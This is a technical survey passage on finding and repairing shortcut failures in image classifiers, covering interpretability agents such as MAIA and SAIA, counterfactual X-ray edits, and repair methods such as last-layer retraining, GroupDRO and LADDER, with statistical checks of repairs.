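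Some generated images have the wrong label. In a check of 2,000 images, 3.95% didn't show the requested class and 1.45% showed something from a different WordNet family. Those shares are higher than the baseline failure rates for flies and crayfish, so some recorded failures may be correct classifications of bad images. Long prompts can make this worse. One prompt for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side produced a lemon and no visible saltshaker. If a description makes the generator leave out the object more often, the measured failure rate will rise even when the classifier has no weakness. People should therefore check a random sample of each prompt's failures before accepting the result.

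### Agents that design their own experiments

Wiles and colleagues' pipeline runs the same experiment every time. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) instead let a VLM choose the experiments. Their agent, MAIA, used GPT-4V to write short Python programs that generated or edited images, ran them through the model under study and recorded the results. MAIA looked for settings in which an ImageNet classifier assigned a low probability to a class.

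MAIA also examined 50 neurons (single numbers in the feature vector) of a dog-breed classifier whose training data paired each breed with a particular background. It selected 22 that seemed to respond to the dog instead of the background. The original classifier correctly classified 73.1% of test images that had different pairings. A new final layer raised accuracy to 77.9% when it used all 50 neurons and to 83.7% when it used only the 22 MAIA selected. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that the agent needs supervision because it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples.

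Li and colleagues designed their self-reflective agent, SAIA, to catch such mistakes by making each conclusion predict new results. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has six kinds of tool:

- running the classifier on an image
- retrieving the real images with the highest scores for a class
- generating images from text
- editing an existing image
- describing what a set of images has in common
- displaying results in a notebook that stays available throughout.

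After experimenting with these tools, SAIA outputs a conclusion about which attribute the classifier relies on. A separate copy of the language model then writes ten prompts for images of the object with that attribute, which should score high if the conclusion is true, and ten for images of the object without it, which should score low. A generator makes the images and the classifier scores them. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores, forms new hypotheses and runs more experiments. It can do this for up to ten rounds but usually stops after two to four. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and ten rounds cost about $3.

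In one example, SAIA concluded that a suit detector relied on corporate settings, but some office images scored low and some non-office images scored high. Further experiments suggested that the detector relied on the wearer's sex. In the next test, the images that Li and colleagues show scored between 0.65 and 0.75 for men and between 0.17 and 0.27 for women.

### The 130 test models

It is hard to grade an agent on an ordinary classifier, because nobody has a complete list of what the classifier relies on. Li and colleagues therefore built 130 object-recognition models with known dependencies of 18 types, including colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. Each combines an object detector, whose score is O(x), with a second model that checks for the attribute. For a bird model that depends on beaches, the final score is

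$$C(x) = \begin{cases} \text{a random number from 0 to 0.1} & \text{if there is no bird} \\ O(x) & \text{if there is a bird on a beach} \\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{if there is a bird elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

α sets the strength of the dependency. With α at 0.9, a picture of a bird that would score 0.89 on a beach scores 0.089 in a forest, about the same as a picture with no bird. With α at 0.5, the forest picture scores 0.45, which is harder to tell from ordinary variation. Some models have dependencies that contradict stereotypes, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when men wear the aprons. These models test whether the agent merely repeats familiar biases.

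The main measure, the predictiveness score, is the share of 20 generated images for which the agent's description correctly predicts a high or low score. Li and colleagues plot it by round but don't give the values in the text. The average rose steadily over the rounds at both strengths and approached the score of the true description. SAIA ended with a much higher score than a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no self-reflection. It also beat the best of ten such agents, so the gain didn't come only from having more attempts. Scores were lower on the models that contradict stereotypes, but also improved with more rounds.

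A second comparison suggests a smaller advantage for SAIA. GPT-4 compared two descriptions, one from SAIA and one from a rival method, with the true dependency and chose the closer match. For strong dependencies, it chose SAIA's description 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the rival, where 50% would mean no difference. Many of the rivals' descriptions were evidently about as accurate as SAIA's.

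Self-reflection helped most when a model needed two attributes at once, such as a bench that had to be both wooden and on a beach. SAIA identified both attributes in four of five such models, but in only one of five models where either attribute was enough. The agent without self-reflection did not find both attributes in any of the ten models. Li and colleagues suspect that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute that predicts the scores. An audit could therefore miss one of two separate shortcuts in a classifier.

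Repeated self-testing also brings back the problem of reusing a test. A worthless description that predicts each score correctly half the time has a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of 20 images right, but a 45% chance of doing so at least once in ten rounds. The last self-test that an agent runs before stopping will therefore tend to overstate the evidence for its conclusion. A fair test requires a new set of images after the agent has finished.

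### What the agent found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, which they tested in driving scenes. According to SAIA, CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. SAIA also found that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours cyclists seen from behind or at 45 degrees. The team then selected real photographs with and without each attribute and compared the average scores.

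| Model and object | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, cyclist | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences keep the same direction in real photographs, but their sizes change considerably. CLIP's gap for wine glasses nearly disappears, while YOLOv8's gap for pedestrians doubles. This evidence is again observational, and pedestrians away from crosswalks may be further from the camera or partly hidden, which would lower their scores whether or not the detector uses the crosswalk. The pedestrian result still matters because detection software usually discards detections with scores as low as 0.07, and a car's vision system has to detect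 people who cross outside crosswalks.

Li and colleagues also tested how SAIA handles a faulty image generator. They replaced half of the generator's prompts with blank ones, and SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. In another test, they gave the generator a controlled gender bias while SAIA studied a tie detector that depended on men. SAIA found the dependency at every level of bias, but needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men. Even without added bias, the generator almost always draws a man when asked for a person wearing a tie. If every tie in the experiment is on a man, SAIA can't determine whether the detector is responding to the tie or the man. SAIA often worked around such problems by editing a real image instead.

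Several other projects also test models with generated or edited images. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts inside a model and tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) studies how VLMs choose between images. It repeatedly adjusts the instructions to an image editor to influence those choices, then uses language models to explain what the successful edits have in common. *VLTest* (2026) uses a fixed pipeline instead of an agent. It changes images and questions separately and together to identify failures that occur only when both change.

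### When an edit changes more than it should

Two generated images of teachers, one in a classroom and one in a park, may also differ in the teachers' age, clothing and pose. An edit can keep the same teacher and change only the background. Researchers call the result a counterfactual image because it shows how the original would look with one thing different.

Some programs search for an edit that changes the classifier's answer, which can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. Delzer and Bender give the example of a classifier for smiling faces. If the program changes the answer by making the person smile, the classifier seems to use the right feature, but if it does so by strengthening a watermark without changing the mouth, the classifier may rely on the watermark.

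Image-editing models learn from data with the same correlations as the classifier's training data, so they also tend to change correlated features together. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) found that one edit by an earlier method altered hair colour, gender and makeup at once. The paper's own method avoids this by changing the image along one learned concept at a time. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes edits that made women look older and also put dark patches on their chins, because older men in the data often had beards. If a classifier's prediction changed after such an edit, the cause might be age or the apparent beard.

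Instruction-based editors also make simpler mistakes. Rott Shaham and colleagues saw MAIA's editor remove the wrong object, fail to remove the intended one, or change too much of the picture. They told the agent to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt instead of a bow tie, because these worked better than removals.

### Editing chest X-rays

A collapsed lung (pneumothorax) is hard to edit out of an X-ray without also removing the chest tube, because the two so often appear together. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, needed X-rays with a tube but no pneumothorax to test whether a classifier would mistake the tube for the disease. Their real test set had only 16 such images. LANCE, an earlier editing method, removed the tube along with the pneumothorax.

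Their solution was to give the editor two masks. The edit mask covers the collapsed lung, where the editor follows the text prompt. The keep mask covers the tube, which the program restores after every step of the editing process. The editor may adjust everything else slightly so that no visible seams appear. A filter then checks whether the image changed in the way the text did. Let ΔI be the change in the image's vector in a joint embedding, and ΔT the change in the vector of its description. The score is

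$$S = \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I \rVert\, \lVert \Delta T \rVert}$$

and the program discards images that score below 0.2. This left 628 edited X-rays.

A classifier trained on data in which tubes nearly always accompanied a pneumothorax was right on 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited images. Because poor editing could also have caused this drop, Pérez-García and colleagues tested a second classifier, which had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the tube. It scored 93.7% on the real images and 81.7% on the edited images. If flaws in the editing hurt both classifiers equally, they explain at most 12 points of the first classifier's 75-point drop.

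The same check worked even better for COVID-19. One classifier was trained on positive and negative images that came from different hospitals. Its score fell from 99.1% to 5.5% when the team edited out the disease but left the marks of the hospital. A classifier trained without that shortcut scored 74.4% on the real images and 76.0% on the edited ones.

These edits show that a tube can cause a false alarm. To test whether the classifier misses a collapsed lung when there is no tube, we need the opposite edit, which removes the tube and leaves the lung unchanged. This is harder where the tube crosses the edge of the collapsed lung, because the editor has to repaint the detail that the classifier should be using. RadEdit assumes that the tube and the collapsed lung mostly don't overlap. It also needs accurate masks, and the masks that DiffEdit, another method, predicted automatically often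 included the tube by mistake.

### Checking edits and subtracting their side effects

Automatic checks can catch many bad edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) aligns the original and edited images, then requires enough change inside the target region and very little outside it. This would catch a missing chest tube, but not a beard that appears inside the region the editor was supposed to age. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) gives a VLM the original image, the edited image and a map of the differences. The VLM judges whether the change affects a feature relevant to the task, and a majority vote over several images decides the result. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person can accept or discard each pair. For a medical classifier,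 a radiologist should review at least a random sample, because a general VLM may overlook a subtle change in the lung. *ViRA* (2026) also tests whether the edits in its benchmark leave traces that the models could use as clues.

No check catches everything, so a good experiment also measures how much editing alone affects the classifier. The invented example below uses 100 X-rays, each showing a collapsed lung and a tube. The control edit removes a harmless object similar in size to the tube, such as a heart-monitor wire.

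| Version of the X-ray | Collapsed lungs missed |
|---|---|
| Original | 4 |
| Tube removed | 42 |
| Monitor wire removed | 12 |

The classifier makes 38 more errors on the images with the tube removed than on the originals. Removing the wire adds 8 errors, probably through side effects of the editing, so subtracting those 8 gives a fairer estimate of 30 for the tube.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, define a model's reliance on a feature in this way:

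$$R = P(\text{wrong after the misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong after the control edit})$$

One experiment used 100 images to test whether vision-language models (VLMs) still report an object after it has been erased, when the things that usually accompany it remain. The control question was about an unrelated absent object in the same edited image, so any traces of editing were present for both questions. In a separate check on two models, placebo edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

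Mohammad and Younis also tested whether reliance measured on edited images predicts behaviour on real ones. They digitally pasted misleading words onto images, measured how much each model relied on them, and recorded their own predictions before running the models on photographs of objects with handwritten stickers. Across nine models not used to design the measure, the rank correlation between reliance on the words and being misled by the stickers was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. Reliance on surrounding objects also predicted which models would report absent objects in unedited photographs. These results support the use of edited images much more strongly than a few errors among 30 search results do, but they come from VLMs answering yes-or-no questions and still need repeating with ordinary classifiers.

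## Repairing the classifier

A supported hypothesis tells an engineer where a classifier fails, but the right repair depends on the cause. The main options, from the least invasive to the most, are:

| Repair | What it changes | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain, or send the case to a person | Who answers | A program can recognise the slice, and errors are costly |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | The weights on existing features | The features contain the right evidence, but the last layer underuses it |
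| Reweight examples during fine-tuning | All the weights | The features lack the evidence, and the training set has enough examples of the slice |
| Collect real examples | The training data, then the weights | The slice is rare in the training set |
| Add synthetic examples | The same, with a risk of new artefacts | Real examples are too rare or expensive |
| Correct labels | The answers that every later version learns | People find many wrong labels in the slice |

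For language models, engineers can also change the prompt or the program around the model. Trying the smaller changes first makes sense because they are easier to undo and usually put less of the classifier's existing behaviour at risk.

### Sending difficult cases to a person

Abstaining leaves the classifier unchanged. A program computes the matching score for each new image and sends the images that fit the failure hypothesis to a person. This can start on the day of the diagnosis, while engineers work on a better repair.

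Sending a slice to a radiologist only works if the program can recognise the slice without knowing the true class. It can do this for blurred X-rays, but not for collapsed lungs without a chest tube, because nobody knows yet which lungs have collapsed. Suppose 820 of 1,000 X-rays show no tube, and the classifier misses 20 collapsed lungs among them. A radiologist who read all 820 could catch those 20, but the classifier would then handle only 180 X-rays. Sending only the uncertain cases would take less of the radiologist's time, but could leave out many of the 20, because a classifier that relies on tubes may give a healthy prediction with high confidence when there is no tube.

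### Retraining the last layer

New weights in the last layer can be enough to repair a classifier. Suppose the feature vector has one number for the edge of a collapsed lung and one for a tube, each +1 if visible and −1 if not. The last layer gives them weights of 1 and 2, and the classifier predicts pneumothorax if the weighted sum is positive. A collapsed lung without a tube scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier misses it. With weights of 2 and 0.2, the same X-ray scores 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the classifier catches it.

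Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that real classifiers often have this kind of fault. They trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested each classifier on birds against land, water and plain grey backgrounds.

| Training images | WGA, land and water backgrounds | WGA, grey background |
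|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third classifier was trained without any mismatched backgrounds and did very badly on pictures that had them, yet it recognised the birds almost as well as the other classifiers did once the background was removed. It had learned what the birds look like but gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a classifier's output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately, much as in the example with two features.

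Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) repairs a classifier by keeping its feature extractor and fitting a new last layer with logistic regression. This takes minutes on a single GPU, even for large ImageNet classifiers. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) points out that DFR needs a small set of images in which the groups are balanced.

Balancing has to correct imbalances like the one in the Waterbirds training set, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Only 56 of its 4,795 images show waterbirds on land.

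| Group | Images | Weight per image for equal influence |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.1 |

In the full set, the background alone predicts the type of bird 95% of the time. Taking 56 images from each group reduces this to 50%, so the background no longer helps the new last layer classify the birds, but it leaves only 224 images. Weighting keeps every image but gives the 56 waterbirds on land a quarter of the total influence, so the result depends heavily on the quirks of those photographs.

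Kirichenko and colleagues use equal numbers of held-out images from each group, because reusing the training images gave clearly worse results. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted its training images, including the few exceptions, so the features of those images look better than the features of new ones. In a full pipeline, the held-out images should come from the exploration data.

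The same procedure can show whether the last layer is at fault. If a last layer fitted to balanced data does well on new examples of the slice, the features contain the evidence it needs. If it still does badly with plenty of balanced data, the evidence is probably missing or hard to extract. Kirichenko and colleagues trained models on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label in training, WGA was 0%. A new last layer could still identify the harder image when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but was much less successful with cars and trucks.

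An intermediate option, before retraining the feature extractor, is to train a new classifier on features selected from all the layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) do this in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, noting that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. The method significantly improved worst-group accuracy (WGA) on several benchmarks.

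### Reweighting during fine-tuning

When the features themselves need to change, GroupDRO can train the whole network to do better on its worst group. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, where the loss measures how wrong the classifier's output is. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

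Here θ is the network's weights, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. Suppose a change to the network cuts the average loss on the 56 waterbirds on land from 0.9 to 0.5, but raises it on the 3,498 landbirds on land from 0.10 to 0.12. The change is an improvement under GroupDRO, which minimizes the worst group's loss, but not under ordinary training, which minimizes the total loss, because that total rises by about 48.

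In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and updates it at every step:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

L_g is the group's current loss, and the step size η controls how quickly the weights move toward groups with high losses.

GroupDRO has a serious weakness in large networks, which can fit every training image almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves GroupDRO little to improve, even if the network does badly on new images from one of the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of preventing such a close fit, penalizing large weights much more strongly and stopping training early.

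| Training | Waterbirds WGA, ordinary / GroupDRO | CelebA WGA, ordinary / GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% |

These restrictions made ordinary training worse, because a network that can't fit all the data fails on the small groups first. With GroupDRO, the restrictions raised WGA to between 84.6% and 88.3%. Average accuracy was up to about three points lower than with ordinary training.

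The classifier still generalises poorly on small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy fell 15.4 points from training to test images for the smallest group and 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group and C is a constant chosen by the engineer. This addition is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for one of 3,498, so training gives the smaller group more weight.

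GroupDRO needs a group label for every training image. Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids this by training one classifier, then training a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong. JTT also needs no failure hypothesis, but Kirichenko and colleagues point out that such methods still use a validation set with many minority examples to choose their settings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes how engineers have also used adversarial training in medical imaging. A second predictor tries to tell which hospital an image came from, and the classifier learns features that make this difficult.

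### Repairing a bicycle detector

*GH-ESD* applied GroupDRO to an object detector, Faster R-CNN, that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. After verifying this failure on its benchmark, the pipeline scored the training images for the same property. It marked an image as positive if any object in it scored at least 0.9. Objects were grouped by their class and whether their image was positive, so bicycles in positive images formed one group. The training set had 3,252 images with 7,113 bicycles.

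| Detector | Mean average precision, bicycles | Mean average recall, bicycles |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 27.2 | 39.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the same images | 28.6 | 41.1 |
| GroupDRO with the slice | 33.6 | 47.1 |

Average precision summarises how many of a detector's boxes are correct as it finds more of the objects. The improvement over plain fine-tuning is large and was consistent over three runs.

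However, slice weighting probably does not explain all of the gain. The GroupDRO run used a learning rate five times as high as plain fine-tuning. Its step size for updating group weights, η, was only 0.00001, and training lasted about 2,030 steps (ten passes through the data in batches of 16). Even if one group's loss were higher than another's by 1 at every step, its weight would end up only 2% larger.

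Averaging the loss within each group could still have helped, because it gives rare groups as much influence as common ones. A comparison with plain fine-tuning at the higher learning rate would show how much of the gain came from the groups. The results were also measured on all bicycles, so we can't tell how much the detector improved on the partly hidden ones.

### One repaired head per hypothesis

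LADDER combines last-layer retraining with automatic hypotheses, so it needs no human group labels. Ghosh and colleagues use "head" for the last layer, and their repair has four steps:

1. **Label the attributes.** For each hypothesis, the program uses the matching score to give every image a pseudo-label, 1 if the attribute seems to be present and 0 if not.
2. **Balance the data.** Using these pseudo-labels, the program builds a balanced dataset from held-out validation images for each hypothesis.
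3. **Retrain the heads.** It fine-tunes a separate copy of the head on each balanced dataset and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Five hypotheses produce five heads.
4. **Choose a head for each new image.** The program scores the image against every hypothesis and uses the head whose hypothesis has the highest score:

$$H^{*} = \arg\max_{H}\; s_H(x)$$

Separate heads avoid a shortage of data. Balancing two classes on five attributes at once would require 64 groups, many of them probably empty, while balancing on one attribute requires only four.

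The rule for choosing a head suits failures caused by something present in the image. A waterbird in a bamboo forest scores highly for bamboo, so it goes to the head that has learned not to rely on bamboo. The rule seems less suitable for failures caused by something absent, such as a missing chest tube. An X-ray without a tube has a low tube score, so it tends to go to a head for another attribute, such as trapped air, which the program balanced without regard to tubes. Scores for different hypotheses may also not be comparable, since one hypothesis's test sentences can lie closer to all the images than another's. Anyone using the method should record which head handles the slice that prompted the repair. *GH-ESD* avoids choosing between heads in its classifier repairs by taking each image's highest score over all the slices and retraining a single head on the images with high and low scores.

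Ghosh and colleagues compared LADDER with ordinary training and three other repair methods on five image datasets: two of photographs, one of chest X-rays (NIH), and two of mammograms (RSNA and VinDr).

| WGA | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| JTT | 84.5% | 87.2% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 66.1% |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
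| DFR | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

LADDER had the highest WGA on all five datasets, although its lead on CelebA was under one point. It also led when the classifier was a vision transformer, a different kind of network, scoring 84.5% on Waterbirds compared with 76.2% for DFR. The drop in average performance varied. On CelebA, average accuracy fell from 94.1% with ordinary training to 89.8%, while on the chest X-rays AUC fell only from 87.4% to 86.8%.

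For the medical images, the results don't show that the repaired classifier became better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. WGA on the NIH data is the accuracy on pneumothorax patients without tubes, so a classifier that simply predicts pneumothorax more often would score higher while also raising more false alarms. AUC wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only how the classifier ranks the images. If the rule rarely chooses the tube head for patients without tubes, this explanation for the gain becomes more plausible. The false-alarm rate on healthy patients would show whether the classifier improved or only predicts pneumothorax more often.

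The medical results also have a reported spread of 0.0 over three runs. *GH-ESD* reran LADDER on the photographs and got slightly lower WGA. It notes that the original code uses a fixed random seed, so the reported spread may not show how much the results would vary in practice.

The right baseline for the repaired X-ray classifier's 76.2% is the unrepaired classifier's 60.3%, since both figures are for patients whose annotations recorded no tube. Using the unrepaired classifier's 31% on LADDER's automatic slice would make a 16-point gain look like 45 points. Ghosh and colleagues don't explain why the unrepaired classifier's two figures differ so much.

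### Collecting real examples

If the slice is rare in the training data, the most direct repair is to collect more examples of it. HiBug2 ranks slices by the classifier's performance on them, tags a pool of new images, and selects images from the worst slices first. Chen and colleagues compared this with random selection and with their earlier system, HiBug, using the same number of new images each time. They then tested all the models on a separate test set.

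| Task and measure | Before repair | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| Pose estimation, average precision | 82.2% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Object detection, mean average precision | 65.1% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.3% |

For classification, adding 500 random images gained 3.7 points, while adding images chosen by HiBug2 gained 5.9. The classifier had trained on only 500 images per class, so almost any new data would probably have helped. Choosing images by slice mattered much more for object detection, where random images added 0.4 points and HiBug2's choices added 3.2. An engineer who compares a repaired classifier only with the original will therefore often overestimate the value of the hypothesis behind the repair. It is better to compare it with a classifier trained on the same number of additional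 random images.

New data can also reduce accuracy on other slices. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier for 20 rounds on 20 images of white, sitting teddy bears. Accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%. It also rose from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of the two properties, which suggests that failures on overlapping slices can have a common cause. On slices with neither property, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.1%. Ignoring the overlapping slices, the repair improves average accuracy only if the repaired slice is at least a tenth as large as the group that got worse. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the 20 images. Mixing those images with a sample of the original training data should reduce it.

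When a spurious correlation causes the failure, collecting examples that break it in both classes takes far fewer images than collecting them in only one. In the pneumothorax data from *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, 74% of the 2,379 positive X-rays and 11% of the 2,379 negative ones showed a tube. Equalising these shares by adding only X-rays of collapsed lungs without tubes would take about 13,600 new images. Adding about 1,140 of those and 1,860 X-rays that show a tube but no collapse would also equalise the shares, using about 3,000 new images in total.

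### Adding synthetic examples

Image generators and editors can produce combinations of features that hospitals and photographers seldom record. For example, Pérez-García and colleagues edited X-rays to remove the collapsed lung but keep the tube. They made these images for testing, but similar ones could be used for training, provided that the same patients don't appear in the test set.

The synthetic images should vary the misleading feature, because simply removing it may not help. In Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, the classifier trained on grey backgrounds reached a WGA of only 75.2% on land and water backgrounds, compared with 73.8% after training on data with a strong spurious correlation and 91.9% after training on balanced backgrounds. Training on grey backgrounds had not taught the classifier to ignore land or water. An editor should therefore place birds on many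 mismatched backgrounds instead of just cutting them out.

Synthetic images can also introduce a new shortcut. If every image of a collapsed lung without a chest tube comes from a generator, the classifier can learn to associate traces of the generator with disease. Passing similar numbers of images from each class through the same generator reduces this risk. Some synthetic images will also have the wrong label, as Wiles and colleagues found, so people need to inspect a sample before training. The final test should use real images.

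### Correcting labels

Some apparent classifier failures are labeling errors. If 20% of a slice's test labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will score only 80% there. Correcting those labels removes the apparent failure without changing the classifier. If the training labels are wrong too, the classifier may have learned the mistake, and an engineer has to retrain it on corrected labels.

The reviewers should see a random sample of the slice, including images on which the classifier and the label agree. If they review only the disagreements, corrections can raise the measured accuracy but almost never lower it, because nobody checks for images on which the classifier and the label are both wrong. The reviewers also shouldn't see the classifier's answer, which could influence their own.

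### Wrong pseudo-labels and wrong hypotheses

Errors in pseudo-labels can leave much of a spurious correlation in a supposedly balanced dataset. Suppose a matcher identifies the background correctly in 95% of the Waterbirds training images. It would correctly label about 53 waterbirds as on land, but it would also give that label to about 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds that are on water, so about half of this rare group would be wrong. The other rare group, landbirds on water, would also be about half wrong, because about 175 of the 350 images given that label would really show land.

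If an engineer now takes equal numbers from the four groups, the background still predicts the type of bird about 75% of the time. This is down from 95%, but less than half of the way to the intended 50%. The background would therefore still be a useful cue for a new last layer trained on these data.

Most of the harmful errors are in the two rare groups, which together contain about 456 images. Checking those images by hand would remove nearly all the contamination and take less than a tenth of the work of labelling the whole set.

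A wrong hypothesis does more damage because better labels can't fix it. Suppose a program wrongly reports that a bird classifier relies on yellow feathers, when it relies on the background. If the smallest group for feather colour has ten images, balancing the groups leaves only 40 images, and the background is as strongly linked to the label in those 40 as before. The new last layer then has far too few examples to set the weights for ResNet-50's 2,048 features, and it can still rely on the background. Collecting new images of yellow birds would also waste money.

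### Fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

A repair that reduces a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, as Zhiheng Li and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Their benchmark, UrbanCars, consists of composite pictures of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object that usually match the type of car. If an engineer balances only the backgrounds, the second object still predicts the label, so a retrained classifier may give it more weight.

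*MiMu* (2025) reports a related effect with backgrounds and watermarks. Classifiers relied heavily on backgrounds and less on watermarks. When the training data contained both shortcuts, classifiers relied less on the background, and their performance was between the levels measured with each shortcut alone. Relying on one shortcut seems to reduce reliance on the other, which would explain why removing one can strengthen the other.

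One response is to train several last layers, each against a different shortcut, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also describes. LADDER proposes the types of shortcut automatically, whereas Li and colleagues' ensemble, according to Ghosh and colleagues, needs to know them in advance. Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods on UrbanCars by measuring how much accuracy changed when the background, the second object or both didn't match the car.

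| Method | Mean accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.4% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| LADDER | 92.2% | −1.1 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 95.2% | −2.4 | −2.9 | −5.8 |

With ordinary training, the loss when both shortcut cues are unusual is far greater than the sum of the losses when only one is. When one cue is misleading, the other can often still lead the classifier to the right answer, so testing the cues one at a time greatly understates the danger.

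LADDER has the smallest gaps, but its mean accuracy is the lowest of the three, so Ghosh and colleagues are wrong to describe this as higher accuracy. If the gaps are differences from mean accuracy, LADDER reaches 88.4% when both cues are unusual, compared with 89.4% for Li and colleagues' method. Some of LADDER's smaller gap therefore comes from doing worse on ordinary pictures. Its advantage is that it came within a point of Li and colleagues' method without being given the shortcuts in advance.

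LADDER's separate heads can have the same problem, because the program balances each head on only one attribute. The head that has learned to ignore backgrounds may rely more on the second object. Engineers should therefore test every head on the slices from all the hypotheses and on combinations of those slices.

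## Checking a repair before release

The last test before release compares the old and repaired classifiers on the same confirmation images, held out from both the diagnosis and the repair. The comparison depends on the images that only one version classifies correctly. An image counts as fixed if only the repaired version gets it right, and as broken if only the old version does.

### Comparing the two versions case by case

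McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the fixed and broken cases. If a repair makes no difference on average, each changed case is as likely to be broken as fixed, like a coin toss. With F fixed cases and B broken ones, the probability of seeing so few broken cases by chance is

$$p = \frac{1}{2^{F+B}} \sum_{k=0}^{B} \binom{F+B}{k}$$

Liu and colleagues give these counts for two of EvalRx's repairs. The first had Gemma-4-E2B transcribe each chart in ChartQA and then zoom in to refine its reading. The second added an instruction for the language model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B to copy words exactly when sorting a list. The counts and percentages imply 128 test cases for the first repair and 125 for the second.

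| | ChartQA | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before / after | 49.2% / 79.7% | 12.0% / 25.6% |
| Fixed | 45 | 22 |
| Broken | 6 | 5 |
| p-value | 0.000000009 | 0.0008 |
| Share of wrong answers fixed | 69% | 20% |
| Share of right answers broken | 10% | 33% |

In word sorting, 27 answers changed. Treating each change as a coin toss between a fixed and a broken answer gives about 134 million equally likely outcomes. Of these, 101,584 have five or fewer broken answers, which gives the p-value of 0.0008. The same calculation for ChartQA gives nine in a billion. Either gain would be very unlikely to arise by chance alone.

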